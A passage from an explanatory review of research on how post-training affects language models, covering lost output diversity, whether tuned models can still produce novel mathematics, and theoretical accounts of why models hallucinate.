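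Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't be applied to them. The base model's stories averaged 6.9 modes, while those of the final Think and Instruct models averaged about 2.6. But a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were as varied as the base model's and won about half of their comparisons.

The tuned models' stories had an average similarity of 0.8. Sixteen equally different stories with that similarity would also score about 2.6, so the score doesn't mean that the models can produce only two or three plots. Their stories still contradicted one another more than they agreed. The base model's score of 6.9 isn't a count of good alternatives either, because a base model asked for a story may ramble or write something else entirely. That adds variety no reader wants and would help to explain why the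 base model lost so often. A later section takes up the separate question of whether tuned models' plots are flatter.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tried to measure only usable variety. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the input but leave the program's purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counts if it runs without errors on a set of test inputs, and programs that always produce the same outputs count as one. For example, if a base model writes 8 working programs, all different, and a tuned model writes 24 working programs of 12 kinds, the tuned model scores higher (12/32 versus 8/32), even though half of its working programs are duplicates.

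Among versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, preference-tuned models produced more distinct working programs than SFT or base models. They produced many more working programs overall, though these included more duplicates than the SFT models' working programs did.

For stories, the team let a judge model rate both quality and similarity, and scored each pair of stories as

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

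Preference-tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than SFT models on this measure, but about 2.4 lower without the quality terms. The formula counts quality twice, so a model that doubles its quality and halves its variety gets twice the score. This weighting may suit someone who wants a handful of good drafts, but the result depends on how much quality the user is willing to trade for variety. It also doesn't show whether the base model would have been just as repetitive if it had written equally good stories.

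### Metaphors and the base model's favourites

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn to converge during pre-training and that alignment only reveals or strengthens the pattern. They began with the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and two families of open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Responses were already similar after SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning added fairly little to that similarity.

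This part of the argument is weak because it leaves out the base models, so it can't show whether SFT revealed the similarity or created it. In the smaller Tülu model, average similarity was 0.71 after SFT and 0.80 after DPO. Schaeffer and colleagues, using the same embedding model, measured about 0.71 for pairs that express different ideas. For Tülu, at least, DPO seems to have caused much of the similarity.

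The tuning experiments are more informative. Fortier and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, Zhou and colleagues' small instruction set. LIMA contains no requests for metaphors, so the team added 30, all following the pattern "[topic] is a [image]". None covered the five topics the team planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models tend to choose for those topics.

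Teaching the model the format was enough to reveal a preference for certain images. In 100 attempts per topic, the tuned model most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Averaged over the five topics, the most common image made up 39% of the metaphors. The tuning data didn't supply these images, so the preference must have come from the base model.

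The team then added one more example per topic and tuned the base model again, in separate runs:

- An example with the topic's favourite image raised that image's average share from 39% to 69%, and to 92% for one topic.
- An example with the sixth most common image left that image at 1 to 12%.
- An example with an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect. The model never learned the image, although training had repeated the example about 14 times, and it still compared time to a river in 48% of attempts.

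This pattern is expected if tuning multiplies probabilities that the model already has, since the same amount of training then raises the probability of a likely answer much more than that of an unlikely one.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it, but their own follow-up shows that this is too strong. When they added the sandwich metaphor five to seven times to a dataset of only about a thousand examples, the model learned it. Olmo 3's Think line uses 2.3 million examples, so a habit that appears in one example per thousand would appear more than 2,000 times. Fortier and colleagues reply that models also converge on answers to requests that don't appear in the tuning data. That is a fair point about specific answers, but a general style, such as a preference for safe and familiar images, could spread to new requests from examples on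 other subjects.

### Base models with an assistant's opening line

If the favourites exist before tuning, the right prompt should make a base model produce them. Fortier and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on three base models. The plainest was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which produced varied and often messy continuations, including comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. The second began with three well-known metaphors. The third began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might, followed by the plain prompt. The table shows each model's most common image with the third prompt.

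| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

For Llama, the favourites' average share is 44%, slightly more than the 39% after tuning on LIMA and the 30 metaphors. Light tuning therefore reduced variety no more than the four polite words did. On the topic of time, the base model is about as repetitive as finished assistants. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of the responses from 15 recent models and in 90.2% of those from the 43 older open ones. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested and is by far the least varied of the five here, so results for time alone would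 exaggerate the lack of variety.

A base model has no single level of variety, because it gives more conventional answers after more conventional text. With three common metaphors as examples, 82% of the metaphors for time used a river. When the examples were three less common metaphors, which compared things to a library, a garden and a kettle, the share fell to 27%, and 71% of the metaphors used one of 26 other images.

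Tuning also seems to change which answer is most common, not just reveal it. The Olmo 3 base model usually compared time to a thief, but the sample responses that Fortier and colleagues print from six tuned Olmo checkpoints all compare it to a river. Llama's most common comparison for language also changed, from a bridge to a map. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge such changes and suggest that a base model has several competing comparisons from pre-training, and that the prompt or the tuning data determines which one it produces.

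### Where the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how each team treats the base model. Karouzos and colleagues give it one variety score per task and count anything lower as a loss. Fortier and colleagues show that the score depends heavily on the prompt. If an assistant's opening line also narrowed the Olmo base model's output on the 15 tasks, the 62% loss in SFT would look much smaller by comparison. Both sets of results could then be right. SFT would make a model answer every request as an assistant would, and the base model's assistant-style answers were already similar to one another. Users of the tuned model would still see less variety than in the base model's unguided output.

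The studies disagree about instruction data. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using responses from many different models, because the broader Instruct data left more variety after SFT. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse data would solve the problem. The Olmo results partly support both views. Data clearly mattered after SFT, but by the end of training Think and Instruct retained 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determined when and how sharply variety fell, but not how low it finally went, so they are closer to Fortier and colleagues' position than their advice suggests. However, Think and Instruct also shared a base model and drew on the same pool of prompts for DPO, and either could explain why they ended with similar variety.

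Neither study isolates the cause it proposes. Think and Instruct differ in how many models wrote their training responses, but also in whether those responses include reasoning, in their mix of tasks and in their starting checkpoint. The comparison covers one family of models at one size. The low sampling temperature reduced the base model's variety, so the measured loss may be smaller than the actual loss.

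The metaphor experiments control their data much better, but they cover only one narrow task, with five topics and one tuned model. The tuning examples and the prompts both set a short, fixed pattern, so responses have fewer ways to differ than stories or advice would. Responses to the plain prompt often broke that pattern, so the team's program couldn't always identify the image, which may explain part of the difference between prompts.

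A larger problem is that current base models, including Olmo 3's, have already seen instruction data. If "Sure! Happy to help." makes the base model repeat itself, the model may be imitating chatbots whose responses already lacked variety. The convergence would then come from those chatbots' post-training. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge than the other two.

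An experiment that could settle the question would start with a base model whose pre-training text contains no instruction data and as little chatbot writing as possible. Researchers would tune copies of it on the same prompts, with the same number of examples of similar quality and length. The copies would differ only in whether the responses came from one model, many models, or many people who each answered the prompts independently. Researchers would also test the untuned model with a range of prompts, including an assistant's opening line, and compare only responses that pass the same quality check. Counting distinct ideas would be safer than relying on similarity scores.

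If all the copies had the same favourites, about as often as the prompted base model gives them, tuning would mostly be revealing what pre-training had taught. If variety rose and fell with the number of sources, the tuning data would be the main cause. Running DPO on each copy afterwards would show whether any variety kept in SFT survives preference training. In Olmo 3's Instruct line, it mostly didn't. The human responses would also supply the missing baseline, since a model that compares time to a river four times out of five hasn't lost variety if four out of five people do the same.

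## Whether tuned models can still go beyond what they were trained on

A model that compares time to a river four times out of five has little variety, but it may still be able to produce something new. Extrapolative generation means producing valid or worthwhile text that lies beyond the patterns common in the training data. It depends on how a response differs from what people had already written, rather than from the model's other responses. A model could therefore write a hundred different sonnets without extrapolating, if all of them were built from stock images. If it gave the same new proof of a previously unproved theorem every time someone asked, it would be extrapolating despite the repetition.

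A model's output must be valid as well as novel to count as extrapolation, because a string of random letters is novel too. Mathematics is a good place to test for this because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, and if nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't have been in the training text. Poetry has no agreed test for either validity or novelty.

### How tuning could suppress new ideas

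Original responses are usually rare in a base model's output, and training for reward shifts probability towards likely responses unless a rare one gets enough reward to make up for its low starting probability. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a response that the model never samples, so a good idea that appears once in 10,000 responses will almost certainly go unrewarded. Imitation also makes original responses less likely, because anyone who writes thousands of example responses will write mostly conventional ones.

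Training against errors can also reward caution. Suppose a model can offer either a bold explanation that is right 10% of the time or a safe summary that raters score at 0.6. If a right explanation scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the bold explanation earns 0.1 on average, so training favours the summary. A scientist might be happy to read nine wrong explanations to get the right one, but the reward doesn't reflect that. Efforts to reduce hallucination could make a model less creative for the same reason.

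On long tasks, though, tuning could make original results more likely even if it only makes familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a new proof needs 200 correct steps, each of them familiar, and the model gets each step right independently. At 95% per step, it completes the proof about once in 28,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 13% of attempts. This calculation overstates the effect of errors in real proofs, because a model can notice and fix a mistake.

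### Random numbers, games and poems

The best-known evidence that tuning suppresses originality comes from *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025). The paper compares the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights, with four tuned versions at each size. Three are Tülu 3 models, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The fourth is Llama-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version.

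The first task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the team collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. All the tuned versions favoured 7, as people often do. By a standard measure, their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from equal frequencies as the base models' answers. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones, with or without tuning.

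The models also wrote sequences of ten numbers. The frequencies were more even in these sequences, and three of the four larger tuned models came closer to equal frequencies than their base model, partly by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while the tuned models' most often had none.

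West and Potts raised the sampling temperature of the small tuned models until their output was at least as uncertain as the base model's, but the tuned models still chose numbers less evenly than the base model did. Much of the extra probability seems to have gone to text that was not a valid answer.

Being predictable is a disadvantage in games like rock paper scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't lose on average, but one who favours rock loses to an opponent who notices. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the model's probabilities for its next move. If rock was most likely, the program played paper. In hide and seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

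| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, finished | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, though they fell well short of random play. In hide and seek, SFT accounted for more than half of the drop from the base model to the finished Tülu model. In rock paper scissors, most of the drop came with DPO. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

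For the poetry contest, West and Potts used the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the finished Tülu model. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and the contest on each topic included five randomly chosen poems from each model. Crowd workers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, compared the poems in pairs, separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. They made 720 comparisons. The table shows how many of the four contests each model won with its best poem.

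| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, finished | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all the poems had been equally original, the base model would have won all four originality contests about once in 81 tries. The result is probably not luck, but it rests on four winning poems. Overall preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Half of the base model's poems ranked about tenth or lower out of 15 for preference, so a developer who trained on these judgements would be training against most of the base model's poems.

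Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems began "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two began "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model's winning coffee poem, by contrast, was about adenosine, the molecule whose effect caffeine blocks.

### How much unpredictability shows

The number and game tasks measure whether a model can spread its probability over a given list of options, not whether it can find an option outside the list, which extrapolation requires. A random number generator would get a perfect score on the first task without being creative. A tuned model could also make up for its weakness at random choice by running a line of code, as long as it recognised the need.

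Unpredictability does matter indirectly. If a model gives nearly all its probability to a few responses, repeated sampling will rarely produce its unusual ones, even if they are good. The number and game results therefore show that repeated sampling is a less effective way to find new ideas in tuned models, but not that these models have fewer ideas to find.

The poetry contest comes closer to testing extrapolation, but the judges could only compare the poems with one another and with what they had read before. The poem about sleep judged most original includes the line "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which reads like a pastiche of nineteenth-century verse. Originality in this contest partly meant not sounding like an assistant, and the poem stood out against ten poems by tuned models about gentle darkness and dreams. But the base model that wrote it was trained on much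 of the web and may have been closely imitating old poetry.

West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on a public leaderboard of standard tests did worse at these unpredictable tasks. They suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off but leave the question open. All ten models descend from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and the leaderboard mostly rewards single correct answers. The correlation may only reflect the difference between tuned and base models, without showing that one skill has to displace the other.

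### One attempt or hundreds

In mathematics and code, a checker can identify a rare correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones, so researchers can measure what a model is able to produce as well as what it usually produces. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

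$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has just two problems, and RLVR makes a model much better at problem A but unable to solve problem B:

| Model | Solves A | Solves B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 49% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt, the tuned model is four times as good as the base model. With eight attempts the two are about equal, and with 128 the base model is far ahead because it has a 92% chance of solving B at least once.

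Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics problems, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which had between 7 and 32 billion weights, to versions trained by RLVR directly from the base. The tuned models solved more problems with one attempt, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its tuned version with 128 attempts. One tuned model started nearly 30% ahead of its base on competition problems but eventually fell behind.

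A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, especially over hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one correct solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The tuned model did so for 23 of 25. The results for code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, followed the same pattern. But the starting models in the code experiments had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation, so those results don't compare tuned models with true base models.

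Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR does not teach new ways of reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the tuned model solved. On two of these AIME problems, the base model assigned the tuned model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical solutions. Two problems are too few to support a general claim about reasoning, but the overlap in solved problems supports the same conclusion.

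The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference, as all six left a gap of more than 40 points between the tuned model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. During one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. A higher temperature improved the tuned model's results slightly, but not enough to catch the base model, so a lack of randomness explains only part of the loss.

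Distillation was the exception. A 7B model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Supervised training on another model's work can evidently expand what a model can solve, even though the same kind of training can narrow its responses.

Yue and colleagues' estimate of what a model can solve depends on how many samples they took. A tuned model that solves problem B once in 10,000 attempts would look almost exactly like one that can't solve it. The base model's lead also doesn't help a user who can't tell which of 128 answers is right. RLVR made these models much better for a user who reads only one answer.

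### Whether reinforcement learning can reach further

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training was too short or used the wrong problems. Standard RLVR can't learn from problems slightly too hard for a model, because every sampled answer is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. Pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues continued training, so more steps of the same training would probably not have been enough.

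Cai and colleagues tried choosing the problems more carefully. They sampled a model up to 256 times on each problem to measure how hard it was for that model. They then picked ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it did not solve at all, and trained it on solutions written by a teacher model. Next, they used reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to the model's level. They ran the whole cycle three times.

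Across five models, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The two AIME tests have only 30 questions each, so if most of the gain came from them, each model would have solved about nine more questions. The teacher's solutions also make it hard to attribute the gain to reinforcement learning, since Yue and colleagues had found that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve. But at most 60 solutions would be very little distillation for a gain this large.

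Clay and colleagues tested directly how a model's starting probabilities limit reinforcement learning. They used further training to make a chosen response more or less likely and then applied the same rewards to each version. One task was an AIME problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

One problem asks how many pairs of integers from -100 to 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and $(0,0)$ is counted twice, so the answer is 117. With an all-or-nothing reward for the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 3.9% to 10.2%. When a judge model also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, it reached 92.2%. Some of its solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution, a small example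 of a model learning to compose skills it already had.

Partial credit also helped Qwen3-1.7B with the film quotation it had failed to learn. It reached nearly 50% with a reward for coming close to the exact words, compared with about 10% under the all-or-nothing reward.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the starting model, but their results support a weaker claim. A model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the starting model could already solve the AIME problem. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate fell to zero and stayed there even with partial credit. The model did learn to earn more of that credit, so longer training might have succeeded. Partial credit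 also requires knowing the intermediate results in advance, which nobody does for an unsolved problem.

Another experiment in the same study shows that a higher score doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. When the team gave random rewards for responses to 100 mathematics problems, a Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics improved on mathematics tests. The same training cut an Olmo 3 SFT model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. Training seems to have strengthened each model's existing habits, and Qwen's were more useful.

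### Unsolved problems in mathematics

By late 2026, tuned models were producing mathematics that went beyond their training data. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model". Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

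*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. Forty-two percent came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs, which are much harder to reach by trial and error.

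OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open mathematical problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. Even a few valid solutions would be enough to show that the model can extrapolate. The proofs may well combine known techniques, as many human proofs do, but a valid combination that nobody had found before still lies beyond the common patterns in the training data.

Brute repetition doesn't explain the results either. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten solutions to long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof, found by an internal version of its Astra model. Finding them would have taken roughly $2,000 worth of tokens.

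At least in mathematics, these results rule out the strongest version of the worry about tuning, that a model that follows prompts and works as an agent can't produce anything new. They don't contradict Yue and colleagues, though, because going beyond the training data is different from going beyond the base model. A base model may be capable of every step in a new proof and still have almost no chance of writing all the steps in order. Reinforcement learning could then make the proof achievable without teaching any new step. With proofs this long, no realistic number of samples from the base model would produce the proof, so it matters little in practice whether reinforcement learning taught the ability or made it reliable.

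The results also don't show which training stage supplied the ability. Pre-training on mathematical papers could have provided most of the techniques, and reinforcement learning could have trained the model to keep checking and repairing a long argument. A larger base model, better training data or more computing time per problem could each account for part of the progress since 2025. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't reconstruct how the model found most of the others.

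OpenAI could separate the effects of the training stages by running the base model and each later checkpoint on the same 4,000 problems, with the same computing budget, and checking the answers with Lean. If the base model solved some problems that the finished model never did, tuning would have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, even while greatly increasing its output. Yue and colleagues' results make that plausible for small models, but they are weak evidence about a much stronger model like this one.

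### Checkable and open-ended work

Progress in mathematics may not carry over to work that a program can't check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, although they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The training methods are a good reason to expect such a gap. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unusual, and developers can sample many attempts and use the checker to discard the failures. A reward model for essays or poems is trained on people's preferences, and in West and Potts' contest those preferences had almost nothing to do with originality.

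The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks could grow even if tuning hasn't damaged open-ended work. Performance on checkable tasks could be rising quickly while originality on open-ended ones stays the same or improves slowly. To show a loss, researchers would need to compare current base and tuned models on open-ended tasks, have experts judge the results, and search the training text for close matches. The poetry contest is a small, early version of that comparison.

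Deciding which questions are worth asking is an open-ended part of mathematics. It is also a form of extrapolation, and Lean can't check whether a question is interesting. In the October release, people chose the problems and stated them precisely before the model worked on them.

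## Which stage of training produces hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents a plausible false statement as true, such as a wrong birthday for a little-known person. It can do this because it learns patterns instead of a fixed list of statements, which also lets it write sentences that appear nowhere in its training text. Some theorists trace hallucination to pre-training and argue that any model that predicts text well will hallucinate. Others blame tuning, which can teach a model to answer questions whose answers it never learned. The evidence below concerns false statements about the world, and the next section covers claims that a supplied text doesn't support.

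### Why predicting text leads to errors

According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. The proof turns a text generator into a classifier and shows that the classifier's mistakes imply mistakes in the generated text.

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors. The training text contains only valid statements. Half of the classifier's test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier labels a statement "valid" if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and "error" otherwise.

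The classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

- **It labels an error "valid".** The model must then generate that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$. Since each error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there.
- **It labels a valid statement "error".** If the model is well calibrated, it gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can take up only a little of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

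Adding up both kinds gives

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on the test. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model and the training text each give to the statements above the threshold.

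Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model always names a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore labels every date "error". Its only mistake is the correct date, but it scores just 50% on the test. The bound then implies that at least $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, of the model's answers are wrong. The actual share is 364 out of 365.

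The argument needs $\delta$ to be small, and pre-training pushes it lower. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities by a single factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training would tend to make that correction. The argument doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time or on false statements in the training data, which would only add to the errors.

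### Facts that appear only once

No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model can only memorise it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already linked errors on such facts to how often the facts appear in the training data. The later proof extends this result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". It implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

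The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data estimates how much the data has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person. Then the next person someone asks about has roughly a 20% chance of not being in the data. A calibrated model will give birthdays for these missing people as readily as the training text gives birthdays for others, and nearly all of those answers will be wrong. The errors need not be on the birthdays that appeared once, since the model may have memorised those.

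The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If $s$ is the share of facts that appear once and $N$ the number of training examples, it says

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If $s$ is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate must be at least about 18% for 100 million examples, but only 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate very close to $s$, so for large datasets the bound can't be much higher.

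This explains why models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, since those facts appear many times in the training data. It explains less well why models are known for inventing book and article titles, since real titles also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to models that represent the information poorly.

Letter counting is another example of a poor fit. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, probably because it reads text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Training the model to write out its reasoning apparently fixed this error, which more training text might not have done.

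### What "I don't know" does to the argument

The bound applies to models that stay calibrated, so a model can avoid it by becoming miscalibrated in a useful way. Suppose the training text states a birthday 80% of the time and says it is unknown the other 20%. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is 0.8, so the bound sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

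GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, but we can't tell from that alone whether post-training made hallucination better or worse. A model that stopped hallucinating would have to lose the kind of calibration that $\delta$ measures. However, a model can also lose calibration by becoming overconfident, which produces more false answers. GPT-4's calibration error also differs from $\delta$ because it averages over many levels of confidence, while $\delta$ uses a single threshold.

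Pre-training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge and teaches it to answer about as often as people do in writing, though people mostly write about things they know. The proof leaves a clear role for post-training, which could teach the model not to answer when it lacks the knowledge. A separate group of proofs addresses whether this would make the model worse in other ways.

### Producing everything that is valid

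*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary secretly picks a language from a list of candidates that the generator can consult. A language here is any infinite set of strings, which count as the valid ones. The adversary then reveals these strings one by one, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each one, the generator has to produce a new string, without being told whether it is valid. The generator wins if it eventually stops making mistakes.

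Integers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every $n$, the set of integers from $-n$ upwards. After the generator has seen every integer from −5 to 100, the evidence doesn't show whether the secret set starts at −5. The generator can safely output 101, 102 and so on, because every candidate that fits the evidence contains them, but it then never produces −6. Outputting −6 is a mistake if the set does start at −5. Waiting for more examples doesn't remove this risk, because the adversary can reveal −6 as soon as the generator treats −5 as the lowest number.

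Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can win for any list of candidate languages that can be numbered, even an infinite one. This is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that no method can reliably identify which language the adversary picked. The winning generator keeps narrowing the range it draws from, so it may end up producing only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse.

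Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator that learns from random samples, rather than examples chosen by an adversary, can have breadth without hallucinating. A generator has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string that it hasn't seen. They prove that, for most interesting lists of candidate languages, breadth without hallucination is impossible for a large class of generators, which includes models that write one token at a time.

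The proof is by contradiction. If a generator's possible outputs matched the secret language exactly, someone could identify the language by checking which strings the generator can produce. Gold and Angluin's results show that identifying the language is impossible for these lists. The impossibility still holds if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings, at least for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

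The conflict disappears if the generator also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. It can then go down the list and choose the first candidate that fits all the examples so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the right one either lacks some valid string or contains some invalid one, so an example will eventually rule it out. In the number game, learning that −6 is invalid would show where the set stops. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training supplies such negative examples and could reduce hallucination while limiting mode collapse. The solution of the RLHF objective, by contrast, implies that tuning causes narrowing.

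Later work measures how much breadth a generator has to give up to avoid errors. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) found a method that always wins the game and still covers a positive fraction of the language. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) reported that if the strings are ranked, for instance by importance, one generator can always cover half of them. By this measure, a generator can avoid errors without giving up breadth, because even one that knew the secret language from the start could guarantee no more than half. The adversary can reveal about half the strings before the generator gets to them.

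A stricter measure requires good coverage in every large stretch of the language, so a generator can't make up for neglecting one topic by covering others well. By this measure, the best possible guarantee ranges from half down to zero, depending on the list of candidate languages. When strings vary along several dimensions, such as topic and style, a generator may also have to do worse on one possible language to do better on another.

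### What the proofs leave out

The impossibility proof is about what a generator can ever produce, not how often it does so. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, a valid string counts as covered and an invalid one as a hallucination. Nearly all language models give every string a nonzero probability, so by this standard they all hallucinate, whatever their training. Users care how often a model hallucinates, but Kalavasis and colleagues list the trade-off between that rate and the share of the language missed as an open problem.

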